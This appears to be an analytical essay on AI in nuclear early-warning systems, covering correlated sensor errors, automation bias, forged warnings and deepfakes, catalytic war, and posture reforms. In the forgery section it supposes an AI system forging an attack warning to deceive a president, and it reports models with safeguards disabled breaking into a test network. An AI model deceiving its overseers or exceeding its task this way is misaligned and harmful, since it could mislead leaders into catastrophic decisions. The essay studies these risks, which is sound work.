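The table shows how quickly the value of a second alarm falls as the errors overlap more. As before, it covers 100 million occasions, and every row includes about 980 real double alarms.

| Chance that a false alarm in one sensor also appears in the other | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
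|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Every time | 100,000 | 1% |

Greater accuracy does not easily make up for this. Suppose the AI cuts each sensor's false alarms to a tenth. With the 50 percent overlap, there would still be 5,000 false double alarms, and a double alarm would be real only 16 percent of the time. To get back to 91 percent, the AI would have to cut each sensor's false alarm rate to one in 500,000, which is one five-hundredth of the separate sensors' rate.

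The figures are invented, and a real overlap might be much smaller. Engineers could estimate it by running years of recorded data through the program and counting how often a false detection in one stream came with a false detection in the other. The danger would be greatest if nobody did this, because at a 50 percent overlap about 49 in 50 double alarms would be false but would still count as confirmed by two kinds of sensor under the checklist.

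Officers could avoid the problem by checking the direct sensor data, as they did in 1979 and 1980, but they would need time to check it and the skill to interpret it. The specialists at the 2025 workshop worried that people who rely on machines lose such skills.

Buying two programs instead of one would help only if the programs were really different. Two companies might train their software on the same simulations or build it on the same underlying model. Trump's memorandum criticises dependence on single vendors and tells agencies to buy from several, but it also orders them to share AI models and data for tasks they have in common, which could make their programs more alike.

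### How a summary loses the doubt

A program that merges several reports into one assessment has to leave out some of the information in them. A display that reads "attack likely: 90 percent" could mean that every sensor has detected signs of an attack, or that one has detected strong signs and another is out of order. An officer would want to respond differently in the two cases but could not tell from the number which one applied. Shanahan calls the result "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' view of events.

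Linked programs can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a satellite raises an alarm, and an AI program that assesses Russian intentions takes it into account. The program correctly raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 percent. An officer sees that 1 percent on the intelligence display, does not know that the satellite alarm produced it, and treats the satellite alarm as fresh evidence:

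(0.0098 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0098 × 0.99 + 0.9902 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The officer is now 91 percent sure, as if two independent sensors had raised the alarm, although only one did. No program made an error. People could always make this mistake with ordinary intelligence reports, but they could usually ask the analyst where a figure came from.

Shanahan is especially concerned about AI outside the formal nuclear system, in conventional weapons, surveillance and intelligence networks. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many more systems feed into them or could. A small error in one model could grow as other models take it as input, and leaders might not know that AI had affected the information they received. Keeping AI separate from the launch order does not prevent these errors.

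### Invented detail

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. This text is usually true, but when the model lacks the facts, it may write something plausible but false, which is called a hallucination. Suppose an officer asks a model to summarise a warning at minute 6, when the satellites have reported but the radars have not. Most reports of confirmed launches in the model's training data probably mention radar, so the summary might include a radar detection that no radar has reported.

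Such an error would be hard to notice because it would look like a real report. If a language model had turned the senseless numbers of June 1980 into a briefing, it might have produced a coherent account of a growing attack, removing a clue that the warning was false.

There is no public evidence that the American warning chain uses a language model. But Shanahan considers language models an immediate and underestimated risk, because federal agencies are already trying them out and their summaries could enter assessments that later inform nuclear planning. In September 2025, Shanahan judged even the most advanced models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since then. As they make fewer errors, each summary becomes safer, but readers also get less practice in finding the errors that remain.

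### Would an officer overrule the machine?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, makes people less likely to catch these failures. It can lead them to act on a bad recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

Automation bias may be weaker in trained soldiers than in the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify a target, then offered them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. This design shows both when people follow bad advice from a machine and when they reject good advice. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 civilians of similar age and education, who were drawn from an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz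 and Kahn published in 2024.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were the 45 percent of invitees who volunteered, and all were training for the US Army, while the civilians came from nine countries. The results are encouraging, but the experiment was very different from nuclear warning. Most cadets needed about twelve minutes for the entire survey, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. A sergeant at a warning console may have less than two minutes, and may believe that the warheads are aimed at home.

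The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that suggests when the bias is strongest. In it, 2,784 people labelled data with help from suggestions marked as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a warning centre, correcting an AI's mistake takes considerable effort, because officers must telephone a radar site or compare raw data in the few minutes available. But they have much stronger reasons to check than people doing a dull, low-stakes labelling task.

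That difference seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used people hired online for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work similar to their own jobs, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias, or none.

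Duty officers are experts who routinely dismiss false alarms. But no officer has ever seen a massive nuclear attack, so in the case that matters most they would be more like the online workers than a doctor reading a familiar kind of scan. The events of June 1980 don't settle the matter, because officers doubted their screens but still sent bomber crews to start their engines.

A more accurate machine may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators would find it very hard to overrule an AI filter that had been right every day for ten years, even when it was wrong.

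Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a correct result from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Hays cites the same disaster as an example of automation speeding up events until people could no longer deliberate. Both accounts can be true, because a crew with more time could have found out that the system was right. Blind trust and blind distrust of a machine are both more dangerous when people have little time, as they always do under launch on warning.

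The risk from false warnings depends heavily on the officers who check them. For example, if an AI system produced a convincing false warning of an attack once every ten years and officers caught 95 percent of these, one would get past them every 200 years on average. If the system's good record made them less vigilant and they caught only 80 percent, one would get past them every 50 years on average.

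### What AI could catch

Supporters of AI in warning systems point out that the present system also makes mistakes. Human attention is limited, and satellites and radars now deliver more data than analysts can go through in a crisis. Agahi suggests that AI might discard false missile tracks, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Some participants in the 2025 workshop thought it might also offset human prejudices by presenting a more balanced analysis. A duty officer may wrongly see an attack because they expect one or fear being blamed for missing it, and software does not have that fear.

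The four alarms described earlier are a fair test of these claims.

| Alarm | What AI might have done | What else would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Pointed out that the sensors did not support the attack on the screens | A separate computer for tests |
| June 1980 | Pointed out the same mismatch, and the senseless numbers | Proper checks on outgoing messages |
| September 1983 | Recognised reflected sunlight, given the right training data | Waiting for the radars |
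| January 1995 | Matched the rocket to Norway's advance notice | Passing the notice to the radar crews |

AI might have helped in all four cases, which is a serious point in its favour. But ordinary engineering or better office work would have dealt with three of them, with less risk of new errors. The case for machine learning is strongest for 1983, because it is best at recognising subtle patterns in sensor data. An AI program that could only lower confidence in a warning, by finding a fault or a harmless explanation, would keep most of these benefits. It could still cause harm by explaining away a real attack, though the submarines would survive the attack.

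There is evidence from conventional warfare that AI saves time. Kahn and colleagues report that about twenty people in an American army corps, using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

Speed was dangerous in targeting too. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, to argue that it is dangerous to rely on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Targeting is also an easier problem for AI than nuclear warning, because analysts select thousands of targets and can learn from the results, while the nuclear attack that a warning system is built to detect may never happen.

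AI could also improve communications, according to Hays, by detecting jamming or a cyberattack and rerouting messages faster than human operators could. A president who was confident that orders could still reach the submarines an hour later would have less reason to order a launch immediately. This use of AI might do more to prevent a mistaken launch than a better classifier would, and it would not require AI to judge whether the warning was true.

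### How many minutes AI could return

The most common argument for AI in nuclear command is that it would give the president more time. Blair's timetable, in which the president has seven minutes (minute 10 to minute 17), allows a rough check of that argument.

Suppose AI did the assessment almost instantly, helped to set up the conference call and prepared the briefing, so that the president was ready to deliberate at minute 5. The president would then have twelve minutes to decide instead of seven. In theory that is a large gain, and in a submarine attack, where the ordinary procedure leaves no time to decide, it could give the president some.

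However, AI cannot make the missiles rise above the radar horizon any sooner. The radars would still detect them between minutes 10 and 15, and the deadline would still be minute 17, so the president would have the same two to seven minutes after radar confirmation. All five extra minutes would come before the radars, the second kind of sensor, could report anything.

| | Blair's timetable | With much faster staff work |
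|---|---|---|
| President ready to deliberate | Minute 10 | Minute 5 |
| Radars can confirm | Minutes 10–15 | Minutes 10–15 |
| Last moment to order the silo missiles out | Minute 17 | Minute 17 |
| Total time to decide | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 2–7 minutes | 2–7 minutes |

Staff could use the early minutes to check whether the satellite was working, look for a harmless explanation or call the other government. But having those minutes would also lead staff to call the president more often about alarms that the radars were about to disprove. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers checked the alarms before anyone contacted the president.

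AI could add time after confirmation only by speeding up the steps between the order and the launch. Some of those steps are slow on purpose. Hays notes that the coded locks on nuclear weapons add friction so that people can make a final check.

The extra time might not last, either. Participants in the 2025 workshop warned that AI could shorten decisions, because a quick analysis encourages a quick response and raises the pace of a conflict. Officers who get an assessment in ten seconds may see three minutes of questioning it as a delay. If Russia or China expected faster American decisions, they might speed up their own.

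The federation found that nobody had compared the extra decision time promised by AI with what could be gained in other ways, including changes of doctrine. One such change would be to plan not to launch until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack. Following that plan would give a president at least ten more minutes than Blair's timetable allows, without new software.

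## How an attack warning could be forged

Unlike an accidental fault, a forger can choose when a false warning appears and make its parts agree. People could tell that the June 1980 alarms were false because the numbers displayed made no sense and differed between command posts. A competent forger would avoid both mistakes. Because forgery is deliberate, past error rates are a poor guide to its risk. A program might mistake sunlight for a missile only once in a million recordings, but someone who had learned what confuses it could still fool it easily.

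A forger could spoof, or feed forged information to, the warning satellites and radars, the networks and displays that carry their data, or the people who interpret a warning with the help of news, intelligence and personal contacts. The sensors and networks are hard to reach. A forger could easily reach people with a false story about missiles, but the sensors can quickly disprove it.

### Who would want to

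A rival nuclear power has little reason to fake its own attack on the United States, because if the fake worked, the United States would launch missiles at that country. Russia or China would gain more from hiding a real attack, or from causing so many false alarms that American officers stopped believing warnings.

A rival might still cause a false warning without meaning to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes Chinese war games that prepare for battles in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives. Shanahan points out that many conventional networks feed, or could feed, into the nuclear ones. Deception meant to mislead American commanders about ships or aircraft could therefore also reach the officers assessing a nuclear warning.

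A third party has a clearer motive, since it might hope to see two enemies destroy each other while it stayed out of the war.

An AI system would have a reason to forge an attack warning on its own only if a nuclear war, or the fear of one, served its goals. There is no public evidence that one has tried. In a King's College London study that AI Frontiers discusses, language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but the researchers had given them the decision, so the result is not evidence that a model would deceive people to bring about a war. Shanahan worries about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision, because their behaviour is hard to predict. An agent told to test a network might put realistic data in the wrong place, much as a test scenario reached NORAD's live screens in 1979.

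An AI system that forged an attack warning would only have to deceive the person with the authority to launch, so it would not need that authority itself. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch. That is probably right, but it would not protect against a forged warning.

### The sensors

To cause a launch by deceiving only the sensors, a forger would have to make infrared satellites and ground radars show the same attack. The satellites would have to detect hundreds of rocket plumes at plausible launch sites. About ten minutes later, radars thousands of miles apart would have to detect hundreds of objects where those missiles should be, and the objects would have to keep moving like missiles while officers conferred. Deceiving one sensor briefly is much easier, but it produces only an isolated alarm, which officers are used to dismissing.

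AI does not make the physical part of this task much easier. It could make the interpretation of the data more vulnerable, because manipulated input can sometimes make a machine-learning program give a wrong answer that no person would give. Resistance to such manipulation, called adversarial robustness, has proved very hard to achieve, according to AI Frontiers. If one AI program interpreted the data from both kinds of sensor, a forger would need to deceive only that program instead of two independent systems. An officer who looked at the direct sensor data might still notice the trick, given enough time.

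### Networks and displays

The 1979 test scenario accidentally produced a false warning like one a forger of this kind would try to create, but officers recognized it as false within minutes because some of the sensor data reached them by a separate route.

A forger would therefore have to alter the processed warning and the direct data together, so that they agreed at NORAD, at STRATCOM and in the Pentagon war room. Officers in all three places would be talking to one another and could telephone the radar sites. By Blair's timetable, the forger would have to maintain the deception for about 15 minutes before a president had to decide.

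AI could make the break-in easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working without human help and with their safeguards disabled, compromised a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run.

This does not show that AI could enter an isolated nuclear system. The models could reach the test network, but an isolated, or "air-gapped", network has no connection to the outside, so a person or a piece of equipment would have to carry in even the most capable program. The test network also had no active defenders, whereas nuclear warning centres have staff on duty at all hours. An error in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. An intruder who got into a nuclear system would still have to produce data that matched the satellite and radar reports.

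The result matters more for the systems around the isolated ones. No network is completely cut off, because its software, spare parts and staff come from outside. The United States vets people in nuclear jobs through a Personnel Reliability Program, but Ankit Panda notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that such programmes have had lapses. The same publication mentions proposals to use commercial systems in the future nuclear command network, which could bring in more connections and suppliers. AI can also help defenders by finding weaknesses before an intruder does. Outsiders do not know which American warning networks are isolated, so they cannot say whether AI helps intruders or defenders more.

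### News, intelligence and familiar voices

Only the president can order a nuclear strike, so a forger would in principle have to convince just one person, though the president's staff would try to confirm the story. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes officials checking satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. A forger could plant material in the last three, but the forgery could still fail if someone asked the duty officers what the warning sensors were detecting.

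AI helps a forger most with this target. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) observes that nearly any participant in a conflict can now produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, video and text of the other side's leaders and commanders. Shanahan expects adversaries to also use language models to write disinformation tailored to distort the signs that analysts watch for before a war, or even a military's internal messages.

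The fakes seen so far have had modest effects. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but they kept fighting. In 2023, another deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. Dumbacher cites both cases as evidence of how convincing deepfakes have become, but neither showed a nuclear attack or is known to have changed a military decision.

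In 2016 a cruder fake appeared on a website called AWD News, which falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, recounts that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. The forger did not need AI, because the story was plausible and the minister did not check it. But no known evidence suggests that Pakistan prepared any weapons in response.

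AI Frontiers reports that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have since reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. This shows that fabricated material reaches the leaders of nuclear states. It is weaker evidence that such material affects their orders, because a politician may share a useful image without believing it. No fabricated footage is known to have caused a nuclear state to raise its alert level.

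### The Hawaii alert of 2018

The best-documented case of a person acting on a false missile warning began with a drill and involved no AI or malice. On 13 January 2018, during high tension with North Korea, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started the drill by telephoning the warning officers and posing as US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters. According to Civil Beat's *Tick Tock of Terror* (2018), the supervisor said "Exercise, exercise, exercise" before and after the message, but the message itself contained the words "This is not a drill". One officer later stated in writing that he had believed the message. As his training required, he sent a live missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

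The agency had made this mistake easy. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, Senate testimony for the federal communications regulator, McGinnis (2018) said that the other officers understood the call was a drill, but one person could send an alert without a colleague's approval. The incoming shift's supervisor had assumed that the outgoing shift would do the drill and was out of the room. The checklist had no procedure for telling the public that an alert was false.

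| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out |
| 8:10 | Pacific Command confirms to the state's top military officer that there has been no launch |
| 8:13 | The agency stops the alert from reaching more phones |
| 8:20 | The agency announces the cancellation on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones, television and radio |

According to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018), which found no sign of hacking, people who could consult the military's sensors learned in three minutes that the alert was false, while the public waited 38 minutes for a correction through the system that had sent it. An ICBM from Russia would take less time to arrive. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* describes people trying to find out online whether the threat was real, including one who forwarded the alert to Pacific Command. In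 a later survey, 28 percent of respondents said they had believed the alert at first, and 45 percent said they had been unsure.

The alert shows how an imitation of military authority can persuade a trained officer, although it did not come from the nuclear warning system or require a decision from the president. AI now makes a particular commander's voice much easier to imitate. Hawaii afterwards required two people to approve each alert, but no second person has to approve a president's launch order.

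Foreign governments can read public alerts too. In a worse crisis, North Korean officers who saw Americans being told to take shelter might have wondered whether the United States was about to attack and was expecting retaliation.

### A fake video and a real fault

If a video showed a foreign leader announcing a nuclear attack, but the satellites and then the radars detected nothing, officers would have strong evidence that the video was fake. There would also be no countdown to impact, so a president would lose nothing by waiting.

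Some false reports are harder to disprove this way. Sensors may miss a stealthy cruise missile, so they may not be able to rule one out. Dumbacher also mentions fake reports of a mobilisation or of a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that spreads radioactive material. But such reports do not give a president a deadline for firing the silo missiles.

A fake video is more dangerous if a sensor or computer fails while people still believe it. The earlier two-sensor example can illustrate this (chance of attack 1 in 100,000, detection rate 99 percent, false alarms 1 in 1,000). Suppose officers think that such a video would accompany one real attack in ten, and would appear on only 1 in 1,000 occasions without an attack. If the video appears and one sensor then raises an alarm, they should put the chance of an attack at

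(0.00001 × 0.99 × 0.1) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.50, or about 50 percent.

The table's right-hand column shows the result if officers know that fake warnings are common and expect a fake on 10% of the occasions when there is no attack.

| Evidence | Officers think fakes are rare | Officers know fakes are common |
|---|---|---|
| The video alone | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| An alarm from one sensor, no video | 1% | 1% |
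| The video and an alarm from one sensor | 50% | 1% |
| The same, but the second sensor detects nothing when it should | 1% | 0.01% |

Neither the video nor the alarm is convincing alone, but officers who see both and think fakes are rare would estimate an even chance that the attack is real. If they wait for the second sensor and it detects nothing, their estimate falls back to 1 percent. Officers who know that fakes are common learn nothing from the video. Deepfakes are therefore most dangerous when they are good enough to fool people but still too rare for people to have learned to discount them.

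People may do worse than this arithmetic suggests. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under pressure tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear. A video seen before the alarm could affect how a president interprets the entire briefing that follows.

A forger cannot easily arrange for a fault to happen at the right time. The United States had four threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. At that rate, a fake that people believed for one hour would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of coinciding with the start of a conference. The present rate is secret and may be much lower. But if forged intelligence persuaded officials for two weeks that an enemy was preparing for war, the chance would be about 1 in 10. A slow deception about an adversary's intentions is therefore more dangerous than a fake video of a launch, and harder for sensors to disprove.

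Deepfakes could also make the truth harder to believe. If Russia launched by mistake and its president called to explain, the American president would have to consider whether the voice was real and whether the explanation was honest.

### A war started by a third party

A "catalytic" war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. During the Cold War, strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never happened. Johnson argues that cyberattacks, AI and drones are making catalytic war more plausible, because a third party might now be able to provoke one without having nuclear weapons.

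For a forged warning to start such a war, four things would have to happen:

1. A third party wants two nuclear powers to fight and expects to escape the consequences.
2. It produces convincing evidence that one of them is attacking the other.
3. The victim's checks do not expose the forgery in time.
4. The victim's leader launches instead of waiting.

Few governments would have a motive to forge an attack warning. A large nuclear war would ruin world trade and could spread fallout and famine far beyond the countries fighting it, and the forger could never be sure of staying hidden. A terrorist group might not care about these risks. A country losing a conventional war might also want to draw a powerful ally into the war, but it would probably be hoping for help rather than a nuclear exchange.

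AI has changed the step of producing the evidence most, though unevenly. Almost anyone can now fake a speech. Johnson thought in 2021 that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning satellites and radars, but that AI would lower the barrier. AI has since become far better at breaking into computers, which supports the prediction for ordinary networks. A group that could fake only the speech would still need a technical fault to occur at the right moment.

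The calculations above suggest that the checks protect well against a single false alarm but much less well against a false picture of an enemy's intentions. The Pakistani minister's tweet shows that a fake can deceive a senior official for a while. It also shows that an official can be deceived without coming close to ordering a strike, at least when there is no deadline.

Whether the leader launches depends on the country's posture. If a country waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, a forger has to cause a real one, which almost no third party could do. Under launch on warning, a forger who has no nuclear weapon could start this kind of catalytic war. China's progress towards early launch also gives a forger more countries to deceive.

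A catalytic war is therefore unlikely, but multiplying four small probabilities would underestimate the risk, because a severe crisis would raise several of them at once. Third parties would have more to gain, officers would be more likely to believe a warning, and a leader would be more afraid to wait.

### Dumbacher's warning and the replies

Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in December 2025 that AI could already make leaders and officers see "an attack that isn't there". In one example, an American leader watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Misleading the president for even a few minutes could be disastrous. Dumbacher adds that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices more than an intelligence assessment.

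Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' publication that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing, partly automated system. This is a reasonable judgement about accidental errors, but it does not settle how large the risk of forgery is, because a forger would look for the rare inputs that fool the system.

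The AI Frontiers article rejects the idea of AI starting a nuclear war but agrees with Dumbacher that AI deception makes human miscalculation more likely. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, seeks better protection against deepfakes from institutions rather than technology. The warning conference is one such institution, because it lets a president hear directly from officers who know what the sensors have detected. It protects only a president who listens to those officers, and Dumbacher fears that a president might instead believe something on a phone.

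A deepfake by itself is very unlikely to cause a launch on warning, as the sceptics argue. Dumbacher's example of a fake followed by a real missile test is more troubling, because satellites would then confirm that something had been launched. No known study has measured how much a fake would change a leader's response to a satellite warning. Researchers could test this in a simulation like *The Nuclear Biscuit* by showing half the participants a forged broadcast before the alarm and comparing how many in each group ordered a strike.

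## Proposals to reduce the risk, and the objections to them

A false warning leads to a launch only if officers miss the error and a president then orders the launch before anyone discovers it. Safety reviews, data sharing and rules on AI are meant to make false warnings rarer and easier to catch, while changes to nuclear posture are meant to prevent a launch if nobody catches the error.

### A strike the president can cancel

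James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and was later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes an option called "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). The president would order retaliation during the warning, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. The strike would use submarines, bombers that had taken off immediately and any ICBMs that survived.

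If no warheads landed, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the strike would go ahead. A president who survived could change the plan after learning more.

The plan removes the president's fear of dying or losing contact with the forces before giving an order. It also guards against the opposite mistake, being too unsure to answer a real attack. Winnefeld, who watched many exercises, thinks presidents are very likely to be unsure in those minutes. Some critics reply that bombers already give the president a strike that can be recalled. Winnefeld answers that bombers are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and might not survive or receive their orders.

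A false warning could still lead to a strike if the president gave the delayed order and then, before cancelling it, either lost the whole command network in peacetime or became incapacitated with no successor at hand. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely.

But presidents might be more willing to order a delayed strike than an immediate one, because it would seem easy to cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president would launch immediately on 1 in 10 false warnings but would order a delayed strike on 9 in 10, and that cancelling fails 1 time in 100. Then 0.9 percent of false warnings (0.9 × 0.01) would end in a strike, compared with 10 percent without the option to delay. At these rates of ordering, the delay would be safer unless cancelling failed more than about one time in nine.

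A larger gap is that Winnefeld would still let a president who felt certain of the attack launch at once. The plan therefore helps only if the president has doubts, and a false warning that two kinds of sensor seemed to confirm might leave none. AI that made one error look like two alarms would produce such a warning.

### The case for leaving the posture alone

Admiral Charles Richard, who headed STRATCOM in 2021, defended the present posture by saying that hair-trigger alert was "not a thing". He compared the missiles to a car in a driveway, which is ready to go but does not drive off by itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* (2021) adds that launching a missile takes far more steps than starting a car, because crews must decode the order, authenticate it, set the target and unlock the missile.

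The comparison is fair for accidental and unauthorised launches. But in a launch caused by a false warning, the driver sets off on purpose after being misinformed, and all those steps work as designed.

One of Heritage's two better arguments is that a real attack would probably come during a war or rising tension, so officers would have good reason to doubt an alarm on a quiet day. That is true, but it gives them no reason to doubt a false alarm during a crisis.

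The other is that the president can wait for the attack to land and still retaliate. Heritage says that launching the ICBMs because of a false alarm would be much worse than waiting out an attack. This is a good answer to the claim that the posture forces a launch, but it also raises the question of why the United States needs the option if a president should use it only when certain.

The usual objection to ending launch on warning is that an enemy is less likely to attack the silos if the missiles might be launched before they are hit. Robert Scher, an assistant secretary of defence under Obama, made this argument.

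### Deleting the option

Wright (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Myth of the “Re-Alerting Race”*, calls for the president to remove launch-on-warning options from the war plans. STRATCOM's commander would then have no such option to brief, and the president would face no deadline for using one. That would remove much of the pressure that Blair described.

Wright replies to Scher that most of the American force is at sea, where an attacker cannot find it, so deterrence does not depend on the silos. This reply is strong as long as the submarines stay hidden, but AI may eventually weaken it. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that AI used to track other countries' nuclear forces could erode confidence that those forces would survive. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear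 Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, think such fears could push a country towards launch on warning.

Deleting the option would also leave the missiles as ready to launch as before. A president who believed a false warning could choose another strike from the Black Book, and the silo missiles would launch within minutes. Wright therefore wants to lower the missiles' alert status as well.

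### Taking the missiles off alert

To take an ICBM off alert, the Air Force would make some physical change that takes hours or days to reverse, such as removing the warhead. The Air Force could not then launch it during the half-hour in which a false warning might be believed. General Eugene Habiger, a former head of STRATCOM, wanted to lower the ICBMs' alert status and said the services would never do it unless the president ordered it. He said the missiles would be off alert "within hours" of such an order.

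The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that it could lead to a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. The posture reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 all used some version of this argument. Suppose both countries have taken their missiles off alert and a crisis begins. The United States puts its missiles back on alert to make them less vulnerable. Russia sees this, suspects that an attack is coming and does the same. Each side might then want to strike before the other has finished.

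Wright answers that there would be no race to put missiles back on alert, because the United States would have no reason to start one. Its submarines would deter an attack whether or not its ICBMs were ready, and if its war plans contained no option to launch on warning, putting the ICBMs back on alert would gain nothing.

This is a convincing account of what a president should do but a less convincing prediction, because generals and members of Congress would surely urge a president to ready the missiles once war looked possible. Russia would also have more reason to move first, since about half of its deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles.

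Still, a race to put missiles back on alert would end with both countries' missiles on high alert during a crisis, and under the present posture they are on high alert already. The extra danger of de-alerting comes during the hours or days it takes to return the missiles to alert. That danger is real, but leaders would have far longer to notice and talk than the minutes they have after a false warning. De-alerting also lowers the risk on all the days without a crisis. Whether that is worth a more dangerous start to a rare crisis depends on how often each danger arises, and nobody has good figures for either.

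### Retiring the silo missiles

If submarines are enough to deter an attack, the United States could go further and retire its ICBMs. No one could then put them back on alert, and a president would never have to choose between launching them and losing them.

Winnefeld would keep ICBMs because they can launch faster than any other nuclear weapon, and because they are a backup if a technical fault disables the other missiles or warheads. Speed matters only to someone who wants an immediate response. The need for a backup is a serious reason, because American submarines all carry the same type of missile, but ICBMs could serve as a backup without being on alert.

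An enemy would also have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos. Without them, an enemy could concentrate on a few submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts, and might find a small attack more tempting. Supporters of retiring the silos can reply that such an attack would not hit the submarines at sea, and that the command posts are already vulnerable.

That vulnerability limits what retirement can achieve, because a president who expected to die within minutes would still want to send the submarines their orders. Retirement would remove the problem of the silos but not this fear, which Winnefeld's delayed response addresses while leaving the silos as they are. The two proposals would work better together than alone, although Winnefeld would not want both.

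### What the pledges of human control cover

Governments have so far found it easier to promise human control than to change their nuclear posture. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged in a joint paper to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this pledge and those that followed.

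The word "informing" matters because it covers the warning. Later commitments are often narrower. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their statement did not cover the information on which that decision is based.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the steps after the president has decided, but a false warning affects the decision itself. In May 2026 the Trump administration returned to the broader wording, promising a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

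Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control. The nuclear powers have not agreed on a definition, though the Pentagon has had its own since 2012. It says a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target without that person's authorisation, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it.

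These pledges rule out an AI system that launches by itself, which few leaders want anyway. AI Frontiers points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a launch. The pledges are still worth having, since a leader who felt weak or cornered might later be tempted to adopt such a system.

### A human decision based on an AI warning

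Suppose an AI program combines satellite and radar data, wrongly reports a massive attack and prepares the president's briefing. The president reads it, thinks for five minutes and orders a launch. A human made the decision and humans carried it out, so the launch would comply with the Biden–Xi statement and section 1638.

It might even comply with the 2022 pledge if an officer had clicked to approve the program's assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says it is unclear what would count as meaningful control when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when events move so fast that they have to. Shanahan (2026) argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the gravest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over the weapons.

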